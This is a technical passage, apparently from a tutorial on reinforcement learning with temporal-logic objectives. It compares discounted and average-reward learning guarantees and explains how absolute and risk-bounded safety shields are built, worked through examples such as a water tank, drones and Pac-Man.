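Another approach is to change what the formula measures so that distant events count for less. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, everything after step 917 changes the total by less than 0.01. An LTL formula does not meet this condition unless it is finitary, because a single late event can change its score from 1 to 0. The condition is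 sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

They apply it to three objectives: discounted reward machines, the two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues, and geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random time. If the expiry probability is 0.1 per step, "eventually reach the goal" means "reach it before a timeout that averages ten steps".

All three have PAC guarantees, but for the changed objective. In the two-action environment with p = 0.000001 and the discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues used, the right action has a value of about 0.09 and the wrong one has a value of 0. With ε = 0.1, either action therefore meets the guarantee, although the right action always satisfies the formula F h and the wrong one never does.

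A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example but not the general problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, makes the policy most likely to eventually reach the goal also earn the most reward under all possible transition probabilities. In their proof, the reliable route to the goal is so slow that a less reliable policy earns more. The methods of Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues preserve the best policy once their parameters are close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

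### Use the average reward and settle for convergence

The average reward per step over an endless run does not shrink distant rewards. However, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximizing this average cannot replace an LTL objective in general if the reward depends only on the current state, action and next state. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average as a car that never visits, because a single trip has no effect on an infinite average. No memoryless reward can therefore make the first car's policy better than the second's, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

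A reward machine solves the problem by counting visits. It pays 1 per step while the count is exactly one and 0 otherwise, so only the correct policy has an average of 1. Le and colleagues prove that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, whatever the transition probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The machine tracks the automaton state and records every transition of the product model seen so far.
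2. From this record, it identifies loops in which the agent could satisfy the formula for ever, and fixes one action for each state in them.
3. It pays 1 per step while the agent is in such a loop and follows those actions.
4. If the agent deviates, payment stops until the agent discovers a new transition.

Because the machine gives a reward for every step in a good loop, a slow patrol receives as much reward in the long run as a fast one. This removes the bias toward frequent progress and the need for a large enough parameter. But the machine can be large, because it needs a separate state for every possible record. The eight moves in the patrol table alone allow 2⁸ = 256 records. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

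The agent still has to learn the best average reward, and no PAC algorithm exists for that either. Le and colleagues prove convergence instead. In round k, their algorithm solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy it produces is optimal, but the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that round.

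Palasamudram and colleagues use a similar idea for the objective "eventually reach the goal". In stage k, their learner assumes that every transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and lowers ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum probability is one in a million, the assumption becomes correct at stage 20. Once ε is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy that meets the PAC guarantee is exactly optimal. Again, the learner does not detect when this happens.

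Neither of these methods is as simple as Q-learning. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) shows that Q-learning can work without a discount factor if every run must eventually end. The method fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of every other end state at 0, and sets γ to 1 in the usual update. The convergence proof relies on the finite expected time to the end instead of a discount factor. On standard benchmarks, the method needed far fewer samples than an earlier one that estimates transition probabilities. It does not apply directly to a cart that can drive back and forth forever, because such loops have to be merged first. Chang and Bansal describe convergence in the limit as close to the best one can hope for with formal specifications.

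### Learn in a single endless run

Most of these methods restart the agent many times, which is awkward for a robot that is supposed to keep working. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, present a method that learns from one uninterrupted run. It uses differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount with an estimate r̄ of the average reward. The error that drives each update becomes

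r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This algorithm converges only if the agent can get from any state to any other. This may be possible in the environment but not in the product model, because the automaton can make an irreversible transition that leaves only one way of satisfying the formula. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton, but not the robot, to its initial state and incurs a penalty.

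Resetting the automaton erases its record of the past, so the method handles only requirements that can still be met after any finite history. These include "keep returning to the dock" but not "never enter C", which a single visit to C violates permanently. The environment must also allow recovery from every mistake, which rules out a warehouse where a collision destroys the cart.

In experiments without restarts, the method reliably found optimal policies where earlier methods failed. But the convergence theorem requires a large enough reset penalty. In the proof, a policy that resets once every 1,000 steps requires a penalty above 1,000, and the designer does not know in advance how rarely a bad policy might reset. Le and colleagues' average reward has no such parameter, but their machine can be exponentially large.

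### Reading a claim of "guaranteed" satisfaction

Papers use the word "guarantee" for all of these results, so a reader has to find out which kind is meant:

| Claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| "Maximises the probability of satisfaction" | Does this require a large enough parameter, and how did the authors choose it? |
| "PAC" | Is there a deadline, a discount or an assumed bound, and does it fit the real system? |
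| "Converges to an optimal policy" | How did anyone test the policy that existed when training stopped? |
| "Satisfies the formula with probability 1" | Does the theorem assume that such a policy exists? |

An optimal policy can also be unsafe. If the formula requires the cart to reach the dock and never collide, and every route carries a 5% risk of collision, the optimal policy still collides on one trip in twenty.

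Measuring how often a finished policy fails is an easier problem. Engineers can freeze the policy and count violations over independent trips of a fixed length. If 10,000 trips pass without a violation, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.03% per trip, without knowing any transition probabilities. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trips without a violation. These bounds apply only to trips of that length under the same conditions, and they do not show whether a better policy exists.

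## Building a shield that rules out every violation

A shield prevents collisions while the cart is still learning, whereas counting violations over thousands of trips only measures how risky a finished policy is. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, now or later. Software finds these actions before the system starts by searching a model of the environment.

Shielding is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues relate it to the supervisory control theory that Ramadge and Wonham described in 1987, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of the controllers below it. Shields are also a form of runtime enforcement, which corrects programs while they run. Bloem and colleagues introduced them in 2015 for systems that respond to inputs but do not learn, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to learning agents in 2017. Fulton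 and Platzer independently developed a similar method based on a theorem prover.

### A game against the environment

The construction starts from two automata. The safety automaton encodes the requirement and enters an error state when a run violates it. The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment that lists everything that might happen after each action. It needs no probabilities and can be coarse, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. If it also includes events that cannot happen, the shield is still safe but may be stricter than necessary.

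Alshiekh and colleagues turn the two automata into a shield as follows:

1. Pair every state of the safety automaton with every state of the abstraction. Each pair is a position in a game.
2. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses any response that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if the game never reaches an error position. This is called a safety game.
3. Work backward from the error positions to find every position from which the environment can force an error. The remaining positions form the winning region.
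4. In each winning position, allow exactly those actions after which every possible response leads to another winning position.

Steps 3 and 4 take only a few lines:

```
losing ← all error positions
repeat
    add every position in which each action has
    at least one response that leads to a losing position
until nothing changes
winning ← all other positions
allowed(position) ← actions whose every response leads to a winning position
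```

A position is losing only if every action has a bad response, because the agent can escape by taking any action without one. Könighofer and colleagues note that the search takes time proportional to the size of the game.

Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, even if the environment is not hostile. In a drone model by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone that flies north moves one cell north or, if the wind pushes it, one cell northeast. The original MDP gives each outcome a probability, but the game drops the probabilities and lets the environment choose the outcome.

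### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank. The energy its heater uses depends on the water level in a way that the designer does not know, so an agent has to learn when to open the inflow valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, with one step per second, the requirement has four parts:

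- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open and X close) → (X X close and X X X close))
- G((close and X open) → (X X open and X X X open))

The third part requires a valve that closes at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that, for three seconds in total. The fourth does the same for opening.

In the abstraction, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and it always flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed.

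The resulting game has 602 states. One is the error state, and another is for water behavior that the abstraction excludes. The other 600 combine the water level with the condition of the valve. This number is consistent with 100 levels and six valve conditions, since the valve can have been open or closed for one second, two seconds, or at least three.

The backward search can be done by hand if the level is counted in whole litres, with 1 to 99 as the safe levels:

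- The first pass finds positions where the valve cannot move yet and the next second could bring an error. These are level 1 with the valve closed for one or two seconds, and levels 98 and 99 with it open for one or two seconds.
- The second pass finds positions that can lead to those. These are level 2 with the valve closed for one second, and levels 96 and 97 with it open for one second.
- The third pass finds nothing new, so the search stops.

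The nine losing positions determine when the valve may move. If the agent opens the valve at level 93, the level after one second is at most 95, which is a winning position. If it does so at 94, the level may reach 96, which is losing. The same limit follows from the requirement that the valve stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by up to 2 per second: 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, while 94 + 3 × 2 = 100.

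Near the bottom, closing the valve is dangerous because the level can fall by 3 litres before the valve may open again. The agent may therefore close it only at level 4 or above (4 − 3 × 1 = 1). Below level 4, an open valve must stay open. The level cannot fall while it is open, because the inflow is at least as large as the outflow.

Once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, the shield allows the following:

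| Valve now | Level | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | stay closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | stay open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | close or stay open |
| Open | 98 to 99 | close |

A simpler check that covered only the next second would allow the agent to open the valve at level 97, because the level could not exceed 99 in that second. The valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow.

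At most levels, the shield allows both actions, and the agent can learn which one saves energy. The shield needs no information about the heater. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, points out that computing a shield is in general as hard as computing a complete controller, but that leaving the optimisation to the learner can make the task much easier.

The size of the game is still a problem. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second, but a game for two such tanks with a shared requirement could have 600² = 360,000 positions, and a game for three could have 216 million. Engineers therefore leave out everything that does not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle models with billions of states, which may still be too few for real applications.

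### Offering safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both prevent the same violations, but they affect the agent differently:

| | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses among the safe actions? | The agent | The shield, if the agent's choice is unsafe |
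| Which learning algorithms work? | Those that accept a list of allowed actions | Any |
| Can it protect a finished policy? | Only if the policy can choose from a list | Yes, without changing the policy |
| Which action gets the reward? | The one the agent chose | The designer has to decide |

With a pre-shield, the learning update should also ignore blocked actions. In Q-learning, the term max Q(s′, a′) should cover only the actions allowed in the new state. Otherwise the agent may value a state for an action it can never take there.

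A post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several, including taking a fixed action, such as braking, and taking the safe action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one, which preserves more of the agent's preferences.

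The reward should normally go to the action that the machine carried out, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, because that action produced the result. Suppose the valve is closed at level 95, the agent proposes to open it, and the shield keeps it closed. The energy used in the next second is then the result of keeping the valve closed at level 95. If the agent records it under "open", its table will show that opening uses little energy. This does no harm while the shield is active, but it would if someone removed the shield.

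Crediting only the executed action also has a drawback. If the table starts at zero and every executed action earns a negative reward, the blocked action's entry stays at zero, higher than all the others, so the agent keeps proposing it. When there are several safe alternatives, the shield then runs its default action every time, even if the agent has learned to prefer another safe one. Penalizing the proposed action prevents this.

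Crediting the executed action can also cause problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which are designed to learn from actions their current policy chose. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared four ways of recording an override on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. It tested them with two kinds of post-shield, one that replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one and another that replaced it with the closest safe one.

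| What the agent records | Random safe action | Closest safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, with the reward received | Good | Poor |
| Proposed action, with the reward minus a penalty | Best | Best |
| Executed action, with the reward received | Worse than the first option | Better than the first option |
| Both of the previous two | Worse than the first option | Better than the first option |

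These results are averages over on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they do not show which option is best for Q-learning. Penalizing the proposed action is a reasonable default, but in one of the grid-world tests of Alshiekh and colleagues, only an agent without such penalties found the best path.

### Why the shield works, and what it assumes

The shield is correct because it keeps the system in the winning region, which contains no errors. The system starts there, and every response to an allowed action leads to another winning position. The shield also never runs out of actions to allow, because the backward search would have marked any position without an allowed action as losing.

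This argument assumes that the system starts in a winning position, that the sensors report the right labels, that the machine carries out the action the shield lets through, and that the environment does nothing outside the abstraction. If a pipe bursts and the tank gains 3 litres in one second, which the abstraction does not allow, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", which counts as a win for the agent whatever happens next. Without this rule, the environment could win the game with a move that the abstraction rules out. But a shield built exactly as described allows every action from then on, so an engineer should connect that state to an alarm or a fallback. The section on changing environments covers what to do next.

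Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the abstraction contains responses that could lead to an error however the agent behaves afterwards. The proof constructs an environment that is consistent with everything observed so far and in which every response the abstraction permits is equally likely. The blocked action would carry a real risk of a violation in this environment. A more lenient shield would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment it is supposed to cover.

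*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) expresses the same property by calling a winning strategy maximally permissive if it includes every other winning strategy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that shields allowing a limited risk cannot combine safety with maximal permissiveness.

A shield interferes as little as possible only relative to its abstraction. If the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at level 94 is safe, since the level can reach only 98.5. A shield built for inflows of up to 2 litres per second still blocks this action. Because the shield guards against the worst case, it also treats rare events like common ones. In the drone example, the search marks cells as dangerous if the wind could push the drone into a building within three steps. If each gust has a probability of 5%, three in a row happen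 once in 8,000 attempts, but the shield still blocks actions that lead to these cells.

The third argument is that a shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. The environment and the shield together form a new MDP, in which the blocked actions are missing or have the effect of their replacements, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. To converge, Q-learning has to keep trying every state-action pair. A pre-shield removes the dangerous pairs, so the agent can meet this condition without driving into walls.

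The shield must follow a fixed rule, because changing its corrections during training changes the MDP. The agent must also observe the shield's state unless the environment's state already determines it. In the tank example, the shield's state includes how long the valve has kept its setting.

The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy if the abstraction is coarse. The argument applies only to algorithms already proven to converge without a shield, which excludes most that use neural networks.

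### What happened in tests

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five simulated tasks:

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Learned faster than without a shield |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Crashes into walls or another robot | 0.6 s | The best path came from a shielded agent that ranked three actions |
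| Car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 s | Never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Submarine game *Seaquest* | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without divers | Not stated | No violations and about the same score |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry and switching too soon | Under 1 s | Reached the optimal policy much sooner |

On the smaller grid, they also trained an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions. It never reached the top reward, which fits the earlier calculation in which a heavy penalty kept the cart parked.

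The proof guarantees that no violations occur, so the faster learning is the more informative result. Some of that speedup may have come from extra updates. When the grid-world shield corrected an action, the agent updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranking of three. The grid-world shields also used exact models of the environment, which a real robot would not have.

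In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated a pre-shield on a grid with two drones. The agent controlled one drone, which had to deliver a package without hitting a building or the other drone. They modeled the second drone as trying to cause a collision, so the shield's guarantee held however that drone flew. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a violation and a small penalty for each step. It learned with a version of PPO that accepts a list of allowed actions. The results were averages over five runs.

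The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned to deliver the package in much less time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many violations. The shield handled the hardest part of the task, avoiding the second drone, from the start.

Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test with an agent that had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. This time, the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to escape, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. Their software, TempestPy, connects shields to common Python tools for reinforcement learning. It can generate models for its own grid worlds, but the user has to write a model for any other task. It also stores every state separately, which limits it to small models.

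### When a shield slows learning or makes little difference

Shields often speed up learning because episodes last longer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives an example in which a robot must reach a goal among obstacles. When the robot chose actions at random, it crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it started to receive rewards early in training.

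The shield made little difference in another task, where the agent had to evade a moving robot. An agent acting at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Rewards were still rare because a shield keeps the agent out of danger but doesn't lead it to the goal. The actions the shield blocked were also rarely harmful, so avoiding them hardly changed the average reward.

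A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues explain that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and learn its task, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from exploring enough to find the best policy. With a post-shield, the agent can also receive rewards for actions it did not choose. Engineers can reduce this reward problem with rankings, penalties or a pre-shield, but an overly strict shield needs a better abstraction.

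### Agents that come to depend on the shield

An agent that never experiences the results of unsafe actions has little reason to avoid them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which the agent could win by cutting off its opponent. The shield blocked moves with more than a small risk of collision. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

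| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

All three policies did about equally well with the shield. Without it, the policy trained behind a shield won far fewer games than the one that had learned from its own collisions. Penalizing blocked actions closed less than half of this gap.

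An agent can learn to manage without a shield if it continues training after the shield is gone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tried two ways of removing the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. One switched it off at once. The other applied it with a probability that gradually fell. These are the numbers of violations, averaged over six tasks:

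| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always used | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Here, even the agent that lost its shield suddenly ended up safer than the one that never had a shield. The result probably differs from *Snake* because these agents had 4,000 more episodes to learn from their mistakes, whereas the *Snake* policies were fixed when they played without a shield. The count for fading out is low partly because the shield was still active some of the time.

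Fading out the shield may be useful when violations are merely inconvenient, but it does not preserve the guarantee. If a requirement allows no violations, even five are too many, so the shield has to stay on after training. Penalizing blocked actions is still worthwhile because it gives the policy some ability to avoid danger if the shield fails.

### Requirements that something must eventually happen

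The shields described so far enforce only safety properties. A cart that stays parked forever never collides, so a shield for G(not collision) does not force it to move.

Liveness is harder because no single shield can allow every acceptable behaviour. The cart can satisfy the requirement F dock by waiting one step and then driving to the dock, or by waiting ten steps or a million. A shield that allowed all of these would have to allow waiting at every step, and the cart could then wait forever. The shield therefore has to force the cart to drive at some point, but whatever point the designer chooses, the cart might have set off by itself one step later. Ehlers states the general result that no maximally permissive strategy exists once the requirement goes beyond safety.

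A shield can at least keep the goal within reach. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, compute the winning region for a GR(1) formula and block every action that leaves it. For a drone, this would prevent the battery from draining too far to reach the destination. As long as the environment satisfies the formula's assumptions, the drone can always still reach its goal, but the shield does not make it go there. An agent that keeps exploring by occasionally trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, but one with a fixed policy may not.

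To enforce liveness, a shield has to give up some permissiveness. Ehlers describes a shield that counts how often the agent deviates from a precomputed strategy that is certain to reach the goal. The agent may deviate n times, as long as it stays in the winning region. After that, the shield enforces the strategy until the agent reaches the goal, then resets the count.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler shield. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger, but at the junction leading there, its policy takes the correct turn with a probability of only 0.1. The shield counts how often the robot passes the junction without taking that turn, adds γ times this count to 0.1, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here γ sets how strongly the shield intervenes and is not a discount factor. With γ = 0.1, four missed turns raise the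 probability to 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. The shield also removes any option whose probability has fallen to a set minimum. If that minimum is 0.1, the robot is certain to take the turn after 80 misses.

The user can raise γ when the battery is low and lower it when the robot has time. Anand and colleagues prove that every run from the winning region satisfies the requirement. They also prove that if the robot can meet the requirement from every state, the user can make the loss in discounted reward arbitrarily small. But a small loss requires a low γ, so the robot may take a very long time to return to its charger.

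A deadline is often the more practical choice, because an ordinary shield can enforce it. For "reach the dock within 30 steps", the safety automaton counts down from 30 and enters its error state at zero if the cart has not arrived. The winning region is the set of positions from which the cart can still arrive in time, even in the worst case. The shield therefore blocks a detour only if it could make the cart late. The countdown makes the game up to 31 times as large.

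This only works if the cart can always reach the dock in time. If a forklift might block the way for more than 30 steps, the environment can win from the start, so no shield exists. The designer then has to extend the deadline, justify an assumption about the forklift, or accept a small probability of missing the deadline.

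## Building a shield that allows a limited risk

A shield that rules out every violation exists only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, which is often impossible. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model that omits these failures understates the risk. In a safety game that includes them, the environment can make the cart's brakes fail in any round, so the shield would never let the cart move. The alternative is to keep the probabilities in the model and block an action only when its risk is too high.

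### Computing the risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability of a violation within the next h steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. Software computes it by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for zero steps, then one step, then two, and so on:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

m(s, h) = the smallest risk(s, a, h) of any action a

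- m(s, h) is the least risk from state s with h steps left. It is always 1 in an unsafe state, and 0 in any other state when no steps are left.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state s′.

Take a drone flying beside a long building. At each step it can fly along the building or away from it. With probability 0.05, a gust cancels the move and pushes the drone one cell closer. In a safety game, the environment could send a gust in every round and win from any distance, so no absolute shield exists. The least risks are still small:

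| Pushes that would cause a crash | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0524 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

With three steps left and one push from a crash, the drone minimizes its risk by flying away. A gust causes a crash with probability 0.05. Otherwise the drone is two pushes from a crash with two steps left, where the lowest possible risk is 0.0025. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or about 0.0524. Flying along the building instead has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

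The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. Könighofer and colleagues usually limit the horizon h because even tiny risks per step can add up to certainty over an endless run, and the shield could then be almost as strict as one that allows no risk.

### Blocking actions above a threshold

A threshold shield allows an action if its risk is at most a limit the designer chooses. Suppose the drone's shield has a threshold of 0.03 and a horizon of three steps. When the drone is two pushes from a crash, the shield lets it fly along the building (risk 0.0049) or away from it (0.0025). When the drone is one push from a crash, the risks of both actions exceed the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest action.

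Könighofer and colleagues tested three thresholds on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with a 5% probability. The horizon was 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around the buildings.

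Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The two shields that allowed some risk also led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or a threshold of 0. The test used a single map, and the shields used the simulator's own wind probabilities, so the test does not show how well they would work with estimated probabilities.

Pranger and Könighofer make such tests easy to repeat with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat themselves, and other moving agents. Their workflow has three steps:

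1. MiniGridSafe translates the grid world into PRISM, a language for probabilistic models.
2. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training.
3. At each step of training, a wrapper gives the learning algorithm a list of the actions whose risk is within the threshold.

TempestPy stores the risks, so changing the threshold does not require recomputing them. A task outside MiniGridSafe needs a model and a function that maps each observation to a state of that model. A mistake in this function has the same effect as a wrong label, because the shield looks up the risk of the wrong state.

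In one test, an agent had to walk past lava on tiles where it slipped sideways with probability 0.1. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

A fixed threshold is awkward in states where every action is dangerous. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their delta-shield allows action a in state s if

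δ · risk(s, a, h) ≤ m(s, h)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The agent always has at least one action left, because the safest one always passes.

The drawback is that a ratio does not reflect how large the risks are. With δ = 0.6, the shield stops the drone from flying along the building even when the drone is two pushes from a crash, because the risk of 0.0049 is almost twice the lowest available risk, 0.0025. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, however, the same shield allows another with a risk of 65%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk, for every δ above 0.

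Jansen and colleagues tested the delta-shield on the game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. For one maze, leaving out the dots reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Even this was too large to handle at once, so they computed the shield separately for each position, with a horizon of ten steps. These are the win rates over 300 training games:

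| Maze | Ghosts | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer.

In another simulation, forklifts fetched packages from warehouse corridors and took them to an exit. Shielding one forklift's decisions at only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings added little. An engineer can therefore save a lot of computation by finding out where collisions happen and shielding only the decisions made there.

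### Small risks add up

Neither shield limits the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of five states, S0 to S4. In each of the first four, action A leads safely to the next state, while action B causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. The probability of a violation within four steps must be at most 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement.

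A threshold shield allows B in S0 because the agent could take A from then on and stay within the limit. The same holds in S1, since the calculation covers only future risk. The shield therefore allows B at all four steps, and a policy that always takes B causes a violation with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Likewise, an agent that takes a 3% risk at each of 20 steps has a 46% chance of a crash, although each action is within a 3% threshold.

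One remedy for the chain is to remember past risks and allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this because such rules are hard to compute and restrict an agent for risks it has already survived. Another remedy is to assume the agent will take the riskiest actions from now on. Jansen and colleagues point out that this can leave the agent with no permitted action.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

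Absolute shields keep every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses a five-state counterexample to prove that no shield can do both for every model when the limit on risk is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a random signal sends the cart into a left or a right aisle with probability 0.5 each. In either aisle, the cart can stop, which is safe, or drive on, which always causes a collision. The five states are the junction, the two aisles, *collision* and *safe*. With a limit of 0.5, the policies that do not choose at random are:

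| In the left aisle | In the right aisle | Collision probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| drive on | stop | 0.5 | yes |
| stop | drive on | 0.5 | yes |
| drive on | drive on | 1 | no |

A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must let the cart drive on in the left aisle, because the policy may be the one in the second row. It must also let the cart drive on in the right aisle, because the policy may be the one in the third row. But then it also permits the policy in the fourth row, which always causes a collision. If the shield prevents this by blocking the cart from driving on in one of the aisles, it interferes with the safe policy that drives on there.

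Giving the shield a better memory does not help, because the violation probability depends on the policy's behavior in both aisles, and a run through the left aisle contains no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. The theorem applies even to shields that know the probability with which the policy chose each action during the run.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

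A shield cannot observe what a policy would do on other paths, so it has to make an assumption. The same paper describes two natural ones. An optimistic shield assumes the policy would take the safest actions on every other path, and a pessimistic shield assumes it would take the riskiest.

The optimistic shield starts from the lowest possible risk of the whole task. For each choice the agent makes, the shield adds the extra risk compared with the safest choice, multiplied by the probability of the run up to that point. If the total would exceed the limit, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk and subtracts the risk that the agent's choices have avoided compared with the riskiest ones. It permits actions other than the safest ones only if the resulting total is within the limit.

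In the paper's example, a task has three steps and a risk limit of 0.2. At each of the first two steps, the agent can take or avoid a risk of 0.1. At the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. The total risk is therefore at least 0.1 and at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Suppose the agent flips a coin to decide whether to take the first risk:

- The optimistic shield calculates an extra risk of 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045. The total is 0.145, so it allows the coin flip.
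- The pessimistic shield calculates a saving of 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405. The total is 0.2305, so it blocks the coin flip.

Both calculations are correct. The coin flip leads to a total risk of 0.145 if the agent avoids the second risk and 0.2305 if the agent takes it.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not enforce the limit. In the aisle example, it lets the cart drive on in both aisles. The pessimistic shield enforces the limit but does not let the cart drive on in either aisle. In the paper's experiments, the pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

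The optimistic shield can also be almost useless for erratic agents. In a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, an agent that acted at random fell in with probability 0.733. An optimistic shield with a limit of 0.05 allowed all the agent's actions, and the probability stayed at about 0.73. This is probably because any particular run of a random agent is very unlikely, so the shield counts each risk as almost zero.

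### Shields that use up the permitted risk

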